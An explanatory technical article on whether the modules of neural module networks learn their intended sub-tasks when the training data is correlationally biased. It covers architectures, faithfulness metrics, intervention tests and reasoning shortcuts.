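# Do the modules of neural module networks perform their intended sub-tasks when training data is biased?

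## How neural module networks work and how they are trained

A neural module network is a neural network that answers a question by chaining together several smaller networks, called modules. Each module is named after the step it should perform. For example, one is meant to find objects of a given kind, another to keep only those of a given colour, and a third to count what remains. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images.

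A module's name describes only the sub-task its designers intend it to perform. Training usually checks only the final answer, so a module can learn a different computation as long as the answers are correct. This becomes easier when the training images contain a regularity that the task does not require, which researchers call a correlational bias. For example, if no cube in the training images is red, a module intended to detect cubes can use colour as well as shape. Most experiments on whether jointly trained modules perform their intended sub-tasks under such bias date from 2018 to 2021.

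### The task and the three parts

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question and returns an answer, often from a fixed list. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of system. A monolithic model encodes the image and question together and predicts the answer directly, while a compositional model reaches the answer through a series of intermediate steps. One argument for compositional models is that monolithic models often rely on regularities in the data. For example, a model that has learned that bears are usually brown can answer "What colour is the bear?" without using the image.

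Neural module networks are compositional models. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) divides them into a program generator, a library of modules and an execution engine. We can illustrate what each part does with the question "How many dogs are black?" and a photograph of five dogs, three of them black.

The program generator turns the question into a program (also called a layout):

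`count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`

This program comes from *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020). It runs from the innermost module outward. Square brackets hold the word a module should work with, and round brackets hold the output of an earlier module. The execution engine takes the modules from the library and connects them in the order the program gives, which produces a network built for this one question. The question "How many cats are black?" would produce a different network from many of the same modules.

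Before any module runs, an image encoder turns the pixels into features, typically a grid with a list of numbers at each location. `find[dogs]` receives these features and the word "dogs" and returns an attention mask, which gives each location a value between 0 and 1. The values should be high on all five dogs and low everywhere else.

`filter[black]` receives that mask, the image features and the word "black", and should return a new mask that stays high only on the three black dogs. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) implements this step by computing a separate mask for "black" and taking the smaller of the two values at each location. For example, a location on a black dog with 0.9 for "dogs" and 0.8 for "black" would get 0.8. A location on a brown dog with 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.1, as would one on a black cat with 0.1 and 0.9.

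`count` receives the filtered mask. In Hu and colleagues' version, it flattens the mask into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for every possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score, which should be "three".

### What the answer teaches

A training example consists of the photograph, the question and the correct answer, "three". The network produces a probability for each answer, and a loss function measures how far the correct one fell short:

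$$L = -\log p(\text{three} \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would change $L$, and the optimizer nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. Write $a_1$ for the mask from `find`, $a_2$ for the mask from `filter`, $z$ for the scores from `count`, and $\theta_{\text{find}}$ for the weights that produce the first mask. By the chain rule, the signal that reaches those weights through the mask is

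$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{find}}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_2}\cdot\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}\cdot\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial \theta_{\text{find}}}$$

No term in this product compares the first mask with the true positions of the dogs. What `find` learns from the example depends on what `filter` and `count` currently compute, and the only outside information is the correct answer, "three". Training all three modules from that one signal is called end-task supervision. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a correct count gives `find` and `filter` very little feedback for learning their own steps.

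Many experiments supply a correct program, called a ground-truth program, along with each question. D'Amario and colleagues use ground-truth programs so that mistakes in parsing the question cannot interfere with their study of the modules. Most of this research used CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes of simple objects, which already has these programs because software generated each question from one. Programs are harder to obtain for questions that people write. For NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, Subramanian and colleagues automatically converted crowdworkers' breakdowns of the sentences into programs for 26,311 training examples. They found the programs largely correct, though some were needlessly complicated.

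A ground-truth program specifies which modules run, in what order, and with which words, but not what the modules should output. A network that trains on the correct program for every question still learns its modules from end-task supervision.

### From hand-built modules to soft programs

In the 2015 design, almost everything except the weights was fixed in advance. An off-the-shelf parser analysed the question's grammar, and handwritten rules turned the parse tree into a program. The leaves of the tree became modules that find things, the inner nodes became modules that shift or combine masks, and the root became a module that produces the answer. Each type of module had its own architecture, and the finding modules also had a separate weight vector for each word, such as "dog" or "cat".

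Andreas and colleagues reached 90.6% accuracy on SHAPES, a small synthetic dataset of coloured shapes with yes-or-no questions, where always guessing the more common answer gave 63.0%. For real photographs, they combined the module network's prediction with that of a second network, which received only the question and could therefore learn regularities such as bears usually being brown. On the development test of the VQA dataset, the module network scored 42.7% alone and 54.8% when combined with the second network.

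In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), the parser no longer determined the program by itself. It proposed several candidates, and a learned scorer chose among them. The scorer was trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the resulting network gave the correct answer a higher probability. The paper also split each module's weights into a set shared by all its uses and a vector for the particular word, so `find[dogs]` and `find[cats]` used the same shared weights but differed in the word vector.

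A year later, Hu and colleagues removed the parser at test time and used a recurrent network to read the question and write the program one module at a time. Training this network from answers alone is hard because the system has to learn which modules to use while the modules do not yet do anything useful. So they first trained the program generator to imitate expert programs, then used reinforcement learning to search for better ones. Each module also received a weighted average of the vectors of all the words in the question. In the running example, the weights for `find` should concentrate on "dogs".

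Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, also learned the program generator, but they replaced specialized module designs with a generic template for every module except the one that brings in the image. The template has one form for modules with a single input and another for modules with two. Each module takes in and returns feature maps of size $C \times H \times W$, that is, $C$ numbers at each location of a grid $H$ high and $W$ wide. `find[dogs]` therefore passes `filter[black]` $C$ numbers per location instead of a mask, and these can encode where the dogs are, what colour they are, or anything else that helps with the answer. Even `count` returns a feature map, which a classifier at the end converts into "three". Accuracy rose sharply, but a person can no longer check a step by looking at its output.

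In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) tried to get the accuracy without that drawback. Their modules for finding, filtering and relating objects pass only attention masks to one another. The "and" and "or" modules have no weights and take the smaller and the larger of two mask values, respectively. Modules that identify a property or count objects still return feature maps, because "how many" has no obvious image region to highlight.

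Mascharka and colleagues compute attention by applying a sigmoid function at each location separately, which is important for counting. In an image with several black dogs, every dog can have a value near 1, however many there are. Many other attention mechanisms use a softmax, which forces the values across the whole image to add up to 1, so three equally clear dogs would get a third each and two would get a half each.

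The last change concerns the program itself. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, replaced the choice of one module per step with a blend of all of them. At step $t$ every module $m$ runs, and the network averages the results:

$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_{m} w_m^{(t)} A_m^{(t)}$$

Here $A_m^{(t)}$ is the memory of masks after module $m$ has run, and $w_m^{(t)}$ is the weight that a controller network assigns to that module. The weights at each step add up to 1. Because the average changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary backpropagation can train the whole system from answers, without example programs. For the black dogs, the controller should put nearly all its weight on finding, then on filtering, then on answering. After training without example programs, the controller put over 98% of the weight on a single module at a typical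 step.

The table gives the CLEVR accuracies of the period. People scored 92.6%.

| Design | Programs in training | What modules pass on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues, 2015 design (as retrained by Hu and colleagues) | Expert | Masks | 72.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2017 | Expert, then search | Masks | 83.7% |
| The same | None | Masks | 69.0% |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2017 | 700,000 ground-truth | Feature maps | 96.9% |
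| The same | 18,000 ground-truth | Feature maps | 95.4% |
| Mascharka and colleagues, 2018 | Ground-truth | Mostly masks | 99.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2018 | Expert | Masks | 96.5% |
| The same | None | Masks | 93.0% |

These numbers are now dated. By 2018 CLEVR was close to solved, and networks without separate modules did about as well as modular ones (MAC reached 98.9%). Work on step-by-step visual reasoning has since moved to large pretrained language and vision-language models, as Ke and colleagues describe. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) names VisProg and ViperGPT as recent progress in neural module networks. Both write Python programs that call pretrained vision models.

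### The Find and Residual modules

Later experiments on biased data mostly compare two module architectures, Find and Residual. Find is based on the finding module of Hu and colleagues (2017), and Residual is based on the generic module of Johnson and colleagues. Despite its name, a Find module in these experiments can have any sub-task, including checking whether one object is to the left of another, because "Find" refers to how its weights are arranged.

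Both compute a function $f(k, s_x, s_y)$. The index $k$ stands for the sub-task, such as "dogs" or "black". The inputs $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the encoded image or the outputs of earlier modules. When a step needs only one input, D'Amario and colleagues fill the second place with the encoding of an empty image. Write $s = [s_x; s_y]$ for the two inputs joined into one. Their Find module then works in two steps:

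$$u = \text{ReLU}(W_1 * s + b_1)$$

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_2 * (\gamma_k \odot u) + b_2\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are convolution weights, small filters that the operation $*$ slides across the grid. $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, constants that the module adds to the result. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The embedding $\gamma_k$ is a learned vector for sub-task $k$. The operation $\odot$ multiplies it element by element with the features $u$ from the first step, which strengthens some features and weakens others.

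Only $\gamma_k$ depends on the sub-task. The network uses the same filters for "dogs" and "black", but the embedding scales different features up or down for each. Training on a question about dogs therefore also changes the filters the network uses for "black".

The Residual module has a full set of weights for every sub-task, which the superscript $k$ marks:

$$r = \text{ReLU}(W_1^k * s + b_1^k)$$

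$$v = \text{ReLU}(W_2^k * r + b_2^k)$$

$$f = \text{ReLU}(r + W_3^k * v + b_3^k)$$

The first line merges the two inputs into an intermediate feature map $r$. The second applies another convolution to $r$ to get $v$. The third applies one more convolution to $v$ and adds the result to $r$; this addition is the "residual" connection in the name. Training on a question about dogs doesn't change the weights for "black" unless "black" also appears in the question's program, although both sub-tasks usually share an image encoder.

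In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) compared the two architectures in this form. To make them interchangeable, they changed Find to return a whole feature map. A Find module in these later experiments therefore does not necessarily produce a mask that a person could inspect.

### Why designers expected modules to specialize

Andreas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a module's label was only "a notational convenience", and that they had not fixed or initialized their cat detector to recognize cats. They expected each module to learn its intended role from the answers and from the reuse of its weights across many questions. On the SHAPES dataset, the colour detectors and mask-shifting modules they inspected behaved as intended.

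## What it means for a module to do its sub-task, and how this is tested

Andreas and colleagues judged their modules by looking at some of the outputs, and most later work did the same. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues criticized this reliance on examples and scored each module's output against an annotation. Other tests measure other properties, and a module can score almost perfectly on one test while failing another.

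### What "modular" can mean

Calling a network modular may mean only that it consists of separate parts. A neural module network is modular in this sense by design, because the execution engine connects the modules listed in the program.

A stronger claim is that the modules have specialized, meaning that each depends only on the information its sub-task needs. If `find[dogs]` has specialized, its value at a dog's location should stay the same when the dog's coat changes from black to brown.

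Subramanian and colleagues call a trained network module-wise faithful to the extent that each module's output resembles what a person would expect from the module's name. They test the modules on ground-truth programs.

A network can have separate parts without specialization. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons, each of which received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd or both even. Each subnetwork therefore needed only one fact about the other's digit (odd or even) and could specialize in its own. Béna and Goodman measured whether subnetwork $n$ did so with

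$$S(n) = \frac{M(n, \text{own}) - M(n, \text{other})}{M(n, \text{own}) + M(n, \text{other})}$$

In one version, $M(n, \text{own})$ is how accurately a retrained output layer can identify the subnetwork's own digit from the subnetwork's neurons, and $M(n, \text{other})$ is the accuracy for the other digit. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a score of 0.5, and equal accuracies would give 0. By this measure, specialization began to rise only when the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between its two halves.

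Béna and Goodman (2025) later studied similar toy networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They found that modules specialized only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Correlational bias makes features harder to separate, which is a reason to expect modules to specialize less when trained on biased data.

Some researchers use "specialization" more loosely. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) measures which module is active for each rule behind the data. By that standard, a module network with ground-truth programs is specialized before training starts, because the program already determines which module runs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) looks for modules whose activity correlates with input classes, a standard that a cube detector relying on colour could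 also meet.

Specialization doesn't guarantee a faithful output either. Suppose `find[dogs]` returns low values on dogs and high values everywhere else, and `filter[black]` has learned to use this inverted mask. The network's answers are correct, and the output of `find[dogs]` depends only on where the dogs are, but that output is the opposite of what the module's name describes.

### Three hard cases

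In the example of the five dogs, suppose `find[dogs]` selects only the three black ones, `filter[black]` passes them on, and `count` returns the correct answer, "three". `find[dogs]` has not specialized, because it depends on a colour that its name doesn't mention. It is also unfaithful, because it misses two dogs. The mask from `filter[black]` is correct, but a module that copied its input would have produced the same mask.

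Other questions can discourage this behaviour. If `find[dogs]` also selected only black dogs for "How many dogs are there?", the network would answer "three" instead of "five" and the loss would rise. Such questions no longer discourage it if the module receives information about the rest of the question, because the module can then select black dogs for one question and all dogs for the other.

A harder case is a `find[cube]` module that uses colour but produces a correct mask on every training image. This can happen with CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR deliberately biased so that shape and colour are correlated. In its training images every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres can have any of these colours. A module could learn to select cubes, or it could learn to select everything gray, blue, brown or yellow that isn't a sphere.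 Both rules pick out the same objects in every training image, but the colour rule would miss a red cube and select a brown cylinder.

The last case is a module whose output corresponds to nothing an annotator could draw. In the network of Mascharka and colleagues, `query[size]` returns a feature map that a classifier converts into "large" or "small". Two networks could represent size with completely different numbers and both be right, so a test has to establish what information the output carries or how it affects later steps.

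### Scoring boxes, text spans and masks

The visual network of Subramanian and colleagues works with boxes instead of a grid. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and modules such as `find` and `filter` give each box a probability. For 536 examples from NLVR2, experts drew the boxes that these modules should select.

A proposed box rarely coincides exactly with an annotated one, so the test first measures how well they overlap. The intersection-over-union of boxes $A$ and $B$ is

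$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Two boxes count as aligned if their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.5. For example, if two equal boxes are offset horizontally by a quarter of their width, their IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 and they are aligned. If the offset is half their width, their IoU is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and they are not.

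A module selects a proposed box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. The scores are then

$$P = \frac{\text{selected boxes that align with an annotated box}}{\text{selected boxes}}$$

$$R = \frac{\text{annotated boxes that align with a selected box}}{\text{annotated boxes}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision ($P$) falls when a module selects things it shouldn't, and recall ($R$) falls when it misses things it should select. $F_1$ combines the two and is high only when both are high.

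Suppose `find[dogs]` selects four proposed boxes in the photograph of five dogs. Two boxes align with the same black dog, and the other two each align with a different one of the remaining black dogs. All four boxes align with a dog, so precision is 4/4 = 1. Only three of the five annotated dogs have a match, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6, and $F_1$ is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If `filter[black]` selects the same four boxes, it matches all three annotated black dogs, and its $F_1$ is 1. The test therefore exposes the fault in `find[dogs]`, but `filter[black]` would get a perfect score even if it only copied its input.

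The numerator is four proposed boxes for precision but three annotated boxes for recall, because several proposed boxes can align with one dog. If recall also counted proposed boxes, selecting five boxes around the only dog in an image would give a recall of 5, above the maximum of 1.

The absolute scores depend heavily on such choices. A perfect module could average an $F_1$ of at most 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box. One network scored 0.11 when Subramanian and colleagues averaged over examples and 0.39 when they averaged over each use of a module. Comparing networks under the same rules is therefore more informative than any single score.

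For text, they used 215 questions from DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages. Here a module returns a probability for each word-like unit (token) of the passage, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the annotator has marked $N$ spans of text, and span $i$ runs from token $t_s^i$ to token $t_e^i$, the score is a form of cross-entropy:

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=t_s^i}^{t_e^i} p_j$$

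A lower $I$ is better. The inner sum is the total probability that the module puts on one span, and the logarithm makes $I$ rise sharply if this total is close to zero for any of the spans. For a question about the longest touchdown, for example, `find[touchdown]` should select every touchdown and leave a later module to choose the longest. If the passage has two touchdowns and the module puts 0.5 on each, $I$ is 1.39. If it instead puts 0.98 on the longest and 0.01 on the other, $I$ rises to 4.63.

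Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best possible score for $N$ separate spans is $N \log N$. A perfect module scores 0 with one span, 1.39 with two and 3.30 with three, so two questions' scores can differ partly because they have different numbers of spans.

Mascharka and colleagues scored attention masks on CLEVR in 2018. They generated 1,000 images and 10,000 questions and checked how often the centre of mass of an attended region (its average location, weighted by the mask's values) fell on the correct object. Recall was 0.86, but precision was 0.41, mostly because the masks had small values scattered over the background. Precision was 0.95 on foreground objects alone.

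The proposed explanation was that later modules could ignore the empty background, so training on answers never pushed the mask values there to zero. Adding a small penalty on the mask values raised precision to 0.90 and recall to 0.92. Doubling the resolution of the image features from 14 × 14 to 28 × 28 raised them to 0.98 and 0.99.

The penalty more than doubled precision, while accuracy on the questions fell from 98.7% to 98.5%. Answer accuracy was therefore almost useless as a guide to the quality of these masks. A mask with the wrong shape can also pass the centre-of-mass test, because its centre can be in the right place even if it covers only the middle of an object or extends past the object's edges on all sides.

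### Reading outputs that are not masks

Liu and colleagues found a way to inspect modules that pass on feature maps. They used CLEVR-Ref+, a synthetic dataset in which the network must mark the objects in a rendered scene that an expression refers to. Berlot-Attwell (2021) explains in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* that all the modules return outputs of the same size, so the final module, which normally produces the marked image, can also run on the output of any earlier step. After `find[cube]`, for example, it should mark the cubes. Most of the modules did their intended sub-tasks, but one did preprocessing instead.

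This test shows what the final module can extract from a feature map, but the next module in the program may use something else in the map, such as the cubes' colour. The method also works only for steps whose result is a region of the image, so it can't test `query[size]`.

Another way to test `query[size]` is to train a new classifier to predict the size from the module's output. A serious problem is that the classifier may learn to do the sub-task itself. When Béna and Goodman retrained the whole output layer of a subnetwork to recognize a digit, the subnetwork performed excellently even if its recurrent weights were random. Its neurons still carried enough information about the image for the new layer to recognize the digit. Béna and Goodman therefore forced the information through only five neurons before the output layer.

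They also compared a subnetwork's activity on pairs of inputs that shared one digit and differed in the other. The same comparison would work for `query[size]`, whose output should be similar for two large objects of different colours but should differ between a large and a small object of the same colour. This test requires images in which size and colour vary independently.

### Human ratings

Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how clearly they could follow the steps of their 2018 soft-program network, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). The raters saw the mask and the most important words at each step. The average rating was 3.47 when the network had trained with expert programs and 3.33 when it had not. MAC, which also works in steps but has no separate modules, scored 2.46.

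Hu and colleagues then hid the network's answer and asked people to predict from the steps whether it was right. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50%. People were correct 62.5% of the time for the network trained without expert programs, but only 54.5% of the time (±6.9 points) for the one trained with them. The network trained with expert programs had the clearest steps, but people couldn't reliably predict when it would fail. Hu and colleagues suspected that it imitated the expert programs without solving the questions that way.

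*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) restates a distinction by Jacovi and Goldberg that applies to this result. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Ratings of clarity measure plausibility. They would also be high for a `find[cube]` module that identified cubes by colour, because its masks on the training images look correct.

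### Changing or removing a step

None of the tests so far shows that a later step uses a module's output. Mascharka and colleagues point out that a network can learn to ignore an attended region if attention is optional.

One way to test this is to change an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this with language models that fill in an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric, before giving a decision. Each task has a fixed rule for computing the decision from the structure, such as adding up the rubric's scores, so the correct decision after each edit is known. If the model's rubric contains a mistake, the test substitutes the correct rubric and checks whether the model's decision changes to match.

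In the dog example, the same intervention would replace the faulty mask from `find[dogs]` with a correct mask of all five dogs, then run the remaining modules. The answer would still be "three" if `filter[black]` works, but would become "five" if it only copies its input.

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, tested whether a step depends on anything besides its stated inputs. They had a language model write its reasoning as a series of named steps, each with inputs and an output. They call step $i$ modular if

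$$P(Y_i \mid F_i, X_i) = P(Y_i \mid F_{\le i}, X_{\le i}, Y_{<i})$$

$F_i$ is the step's name, $X_i$ its inputs and $Y_i$ its output. The right-hand side also includes everything the model wrote earlier, so the equation means that the earlier text doesn't affect the output once the name and inputs are known. To test this, Cohen and Cohen ran a step with only its name and inputs, put the new output back into the reasoning, and let the model continue.

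One experiment broke a step that compares two descriptions of sports by removing one of its two inputs. The model still answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, against 97.4% with the intact step, because it could find the missing description in the earlier text. When the broken step was run in isolation, its output agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time. The final accuracy was still 97.4%, because the model often added another comparison step and used the earlier text to get it right. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65, which revealed a dependence on the earlier text that the accuracy did not show.

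This test can show that a step is not modular, but it can't prove that a step is modular, because more data might still reveal a difference. It also assumes that restarting the model halfway doesn't change its behaviour, and this assumption failed for some steps.

In a module network, the test would compare the output of `find[dogs]` in the full question with its output when it receives only the image and the word "dogs". A difference would show that the word "black" had affected the module's output. The test would not detect a `find[cube]` that uses colour to find cubes, because the image is one of that module's proper inputs and a module that takes colour from it still satisfies the equation.

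Ablation goes further and removes part of the network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Removing part A should impair task 1 and spare task 2, and removing part B should do the reverse. Their index is

$$\text{index} = \max\big(0,\ \min(d_1, d_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$$

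Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the intended drops in accuracy on the two tasks, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the collateral drops from removing the other task's part. If the intended drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the collateral drops are 0.1 and 0.2, the index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Saha and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with tanh activations, removing individual neurons gave an index of 0.00 for two unrelated tasks. The index was 0.37 when they rotated the space of neural activity and removed directions in it instead, and 0.47 when they replaced the rotation with a more general linear transformation. The two tasks used the same neurons but partly separate combinations of them, so removing individual neurons can miss a real division of labour.

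The choice of replacement for the removed activity also matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that supposedly account for some behaviour. Across 14 tasks and four automated discovery methods, ablation scores sometimes favoured a circuit that performed worse on new data. Changing the replacement changed how often this happened and how much worse the favoured circuit performed.

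In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) freeze a trained network and learn which weights to keep for a particular function. They found that common networks fail to reuse the same weights where a function recurs. Béna and Goodman caution that such a search can find a well-performing set of weights even in a random network, so its results should be compared with those from such a network.

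Removing weights shows where a network performs a function but reveals much less about how. Deleting the weights specific to `find[cube]` should lower accuracy on questions about cubes but not on questions about spheres, whether the module recognized cubes by shape or by colour.

### Why modules need testing on held-out combinations

The `find[cube]` module that uses colour defeats every output test above as long as the test images have the same correlation as the training images. Let $f$ be the function that selects cubes by shape and $g$ the one that uses colour. If $D$ is a set of images in which cubes and cylinders keep their usual colours, then

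$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every } x \in D \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score}(f, D) = \text{score}(g, D)$$

This holds for any score that depends only on the outputs, including $F_1$ and the centre-of-mass test. More annotations or a stricter threshold would not help. An ordinary test set would not help either, because it contains new images but no new combinations of shape and colour.

Substituting the correct mask also changes nothing on these images, because the module's mask is already correct. The two functions differ only on held-out combinations such as red cubes and brown cylinders. When Mascharka and colleagues trained their network on CLEVR-CoGenT, it identified shapes with a probability of 0.90 in familiar colours and 0.22 in swapped ones. Their near-perfect mask scores came from a network trained on ordinary CLEVR, where cubes and cylinders have all the colours, so those scores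 don't show what the same design learns from biased images.

The simplest test on held-out combinations measures answer accuracy, which needs no annotation of the modules. The test can also use new arrangements of familiar steps. Berlot-Attwell discusses one such test, CLOSURE, which rearranges the steps of CLEVR questions. A network with the generic modules of Johnson and colleagues failed on CLOSURE even with ground-truth programs, which suggests that its modules did not work as intended in a new order. Passing would have been weaker evidence that the modules worked, because CLOSURE questions are no more complex than CLEVR questions.

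Answer accuracy doesn't show which module failed, and it doesn't always rise with faithfulness. Subramanian and colleagues tested three networks on NLVR2 programs that were longer than those in training or combined modules in new ways. The least faithful network tended to generalize best. But on DROP, supervising the modules directly made them more faithful and raised the score on new kinds of comparison from 32.3 to 78.3. Neither experiment varied how attributes such as shape and colour were paired.

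A more direct test is to give one module correct inputs and score its output on both familiar and held-out combinations. If `find[cube]` succeeds on blue cubes and fails on otherwise identical red ones, its output depends on colour. The cause may still lie outside the module's weights, because an image encoder trained on the same biased data may already have mixed colour and shape in the features that `find[cube]` receives.

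## Why correct answers on correlated data do not settle what a module learns

Andreas and colleagues expected modules to specialize because many questions reuse each module. A cat detector has to work in every network that contains it, which seems to require detecting cats. If the training data is biased, however, the module may be able to work in all of those networks without detecting cats.

### Kinds of correlational bias

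A correlational bias can link attributes, objects, words, program steps or answers.

Attributes can go together in objects, as shape and colour do in CLEVR-CoGenT.

If forks and knives appear only together in the images, `find[fork]` can select the knife and the network will still answer "Is there a fork?" correctly.

If "dogs" appears only in training questions that also contain "black", `find[dogs]` can select just the black dogs and the network can still answer correctly, because no training question is about dogs in general. Bahdanau and colleagues controlled this kind of co-occurrence in the SQOOP dataset by setting how many other object words each object word appeared with.

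If every program that uses `filter` passes the result directly to `count`, the two modules can develop their own encoding for that result, such as an inverted mask that `count` has learned to use.

Finally, answers can go with question types, as "brown" does with questions about the colour of a bear.

### The argument from reuse

The case for expecting modules to specialize has three premises:

1. A module takes part in many different programs.
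2. Only its intended function leads to correct answers in all of them.
3. Training finds a function that leads to correct answers in all of them.

If all three hold, the module learns its intended function. Modules can be reused many times. Andreas and colleagues built 66,549 different programs from 1,995 modules on the VQA dataset, and 164 programs from eight modules on SHAPES.

Biased questions undermine the assumption that each module is used in many different programs. If "dogs" always appears with "black" in the questions, `find[dogs]` can select only black dogs and still lead to correct answers, even across thousands of photographs. If `filter` always feeds `count`, no other module uses its output, so training does not discourage `filter` from producing output in a form that only `count` can use.

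Biases in the images undermine the premise that only the intended function works. Suppose `find[cube]` feeds modules that count, compare and name colours. If two functions select the same objects in every training image, these modules receive the same mask from either one, and the network gives the same answers. Asking more questions about the same images can't distinguish the two functions. Objects that appear together, such as a fork and a knife, are a milder case, because a question about the fork's colour or position could reveal that `find[fork]` had selected the knife.

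A module can become irrelevant when the question type predicts the answer. If every bear is brown, the network can answer the colour question correctly whatever `find[bear]` selects. If bears are only usually brown, the network still needs a working `find[bear]` for the exceptions, but brown bears provide very little signal for training it. Once the network gives "brown" a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, the loss on a brown bear is only −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

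The premise about training is doubtful even when the data is unbiased, because gradient descent may not reach the intended function. If the data is biased, several functions may fit it, and which one the module learns depends on the learning dynamics.

### Four functions that fit the same data

Suppose the training images contain blue cubes, red cylinders, and spheres in both colours, but never red cubes or blue cylinders. Suppose also that the later modules work as intended and that any mistake in the mask from `find[cube]` causes a wrong answer to at least one question.

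The training data then settles what `find[cube]` should do with four kinds of object: select blue cubes, and ignore red cylinders, blue spheres and red spheres. It leaves open whether to select red cubes and whether to select blue cylinders. With two options for each, 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit the data equally well:

| Function of `find[cube]` | The four familiar combinations | Red cube | Blue cylinder |
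|---|---|---|---|
| Select cubes (intended) | Correct | Selected | Ignored |
| Select only blue cubes | Correct | Ignored | Ignored |
| Select cubes and blue cylinders | Correct | Selected | Selected |
| Select blue objects that aren't spheres | Correct | Ignored | Selected |

The spheres reduce the number of functions that fit the data. Without them, four combinations of colour and shape would be missing and 2⁴ = 16 functions would fit, including a pure colour detector that selects everything blue. Blue spheres rule out that detector, but not a function that rejects red cubes or one that accepts blue cylinders.

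The number of functions that fit the training data grows quickly with more colours. In CLEVR-CoGenT, four colours never occur on cubes and another four never occur on cylinders, so by the same count 2⁸ = 256 functions would fit.

The architecture, the image encoder and gradient descent may all make a real module more likely to learn one function than the others. The count shows only that the answers provide no reason to prefer the intended function.

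Adding the missing objects solves the problem only if the questions are informative enough. For example, a new image might contain one red cube and one blue cylinder, with the question "How many cubes are there?" The answer "one" rules out the function that selects only blue cubes, which gives zero, and the function that selects cubes and blue cylinders, which gives two. But the function that selects blue objects other than spheres also gives one, because it misses the cube and selects the cylinder. Asking the same question about a separate image of each object would rule out that function too.

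### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic learning use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a solution like this, in which the answer is correct but the intermediate concepts have the wrong meaning. In the systems they study, a neural network extracts concepts from an input, such as the digits in two images, and a reasoning step then applies known rules to those concepts, such as adding the digits. As in a module network, training usually supervises only the final label.

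Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability that the system gives to the correct labels in the training set, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $C$ is the predicted concepts, $G$ is the true concepts and $X$ is the input. The first condition means that no other weights would fit the labels better, so a shortcut is not a sign of too little training. The second means that the predicted concepts still differ from the true ones.

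In simple cases we can count the shortcuts. Let $\alpha$ be the function that turns the true concepts $g$ into the predicted ones, and let $\beta$ be the reasoning step. The system labels every training example correctly if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The intended solution is the $\alpha$ that leaves every concept unchanged. Any other $\alpha$ that satisfies the equation is a shortcut.

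*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with handwritten digits. The training set has only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network reads each image separately. It could read all four digits correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 ways of reading the digits fit both examples, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

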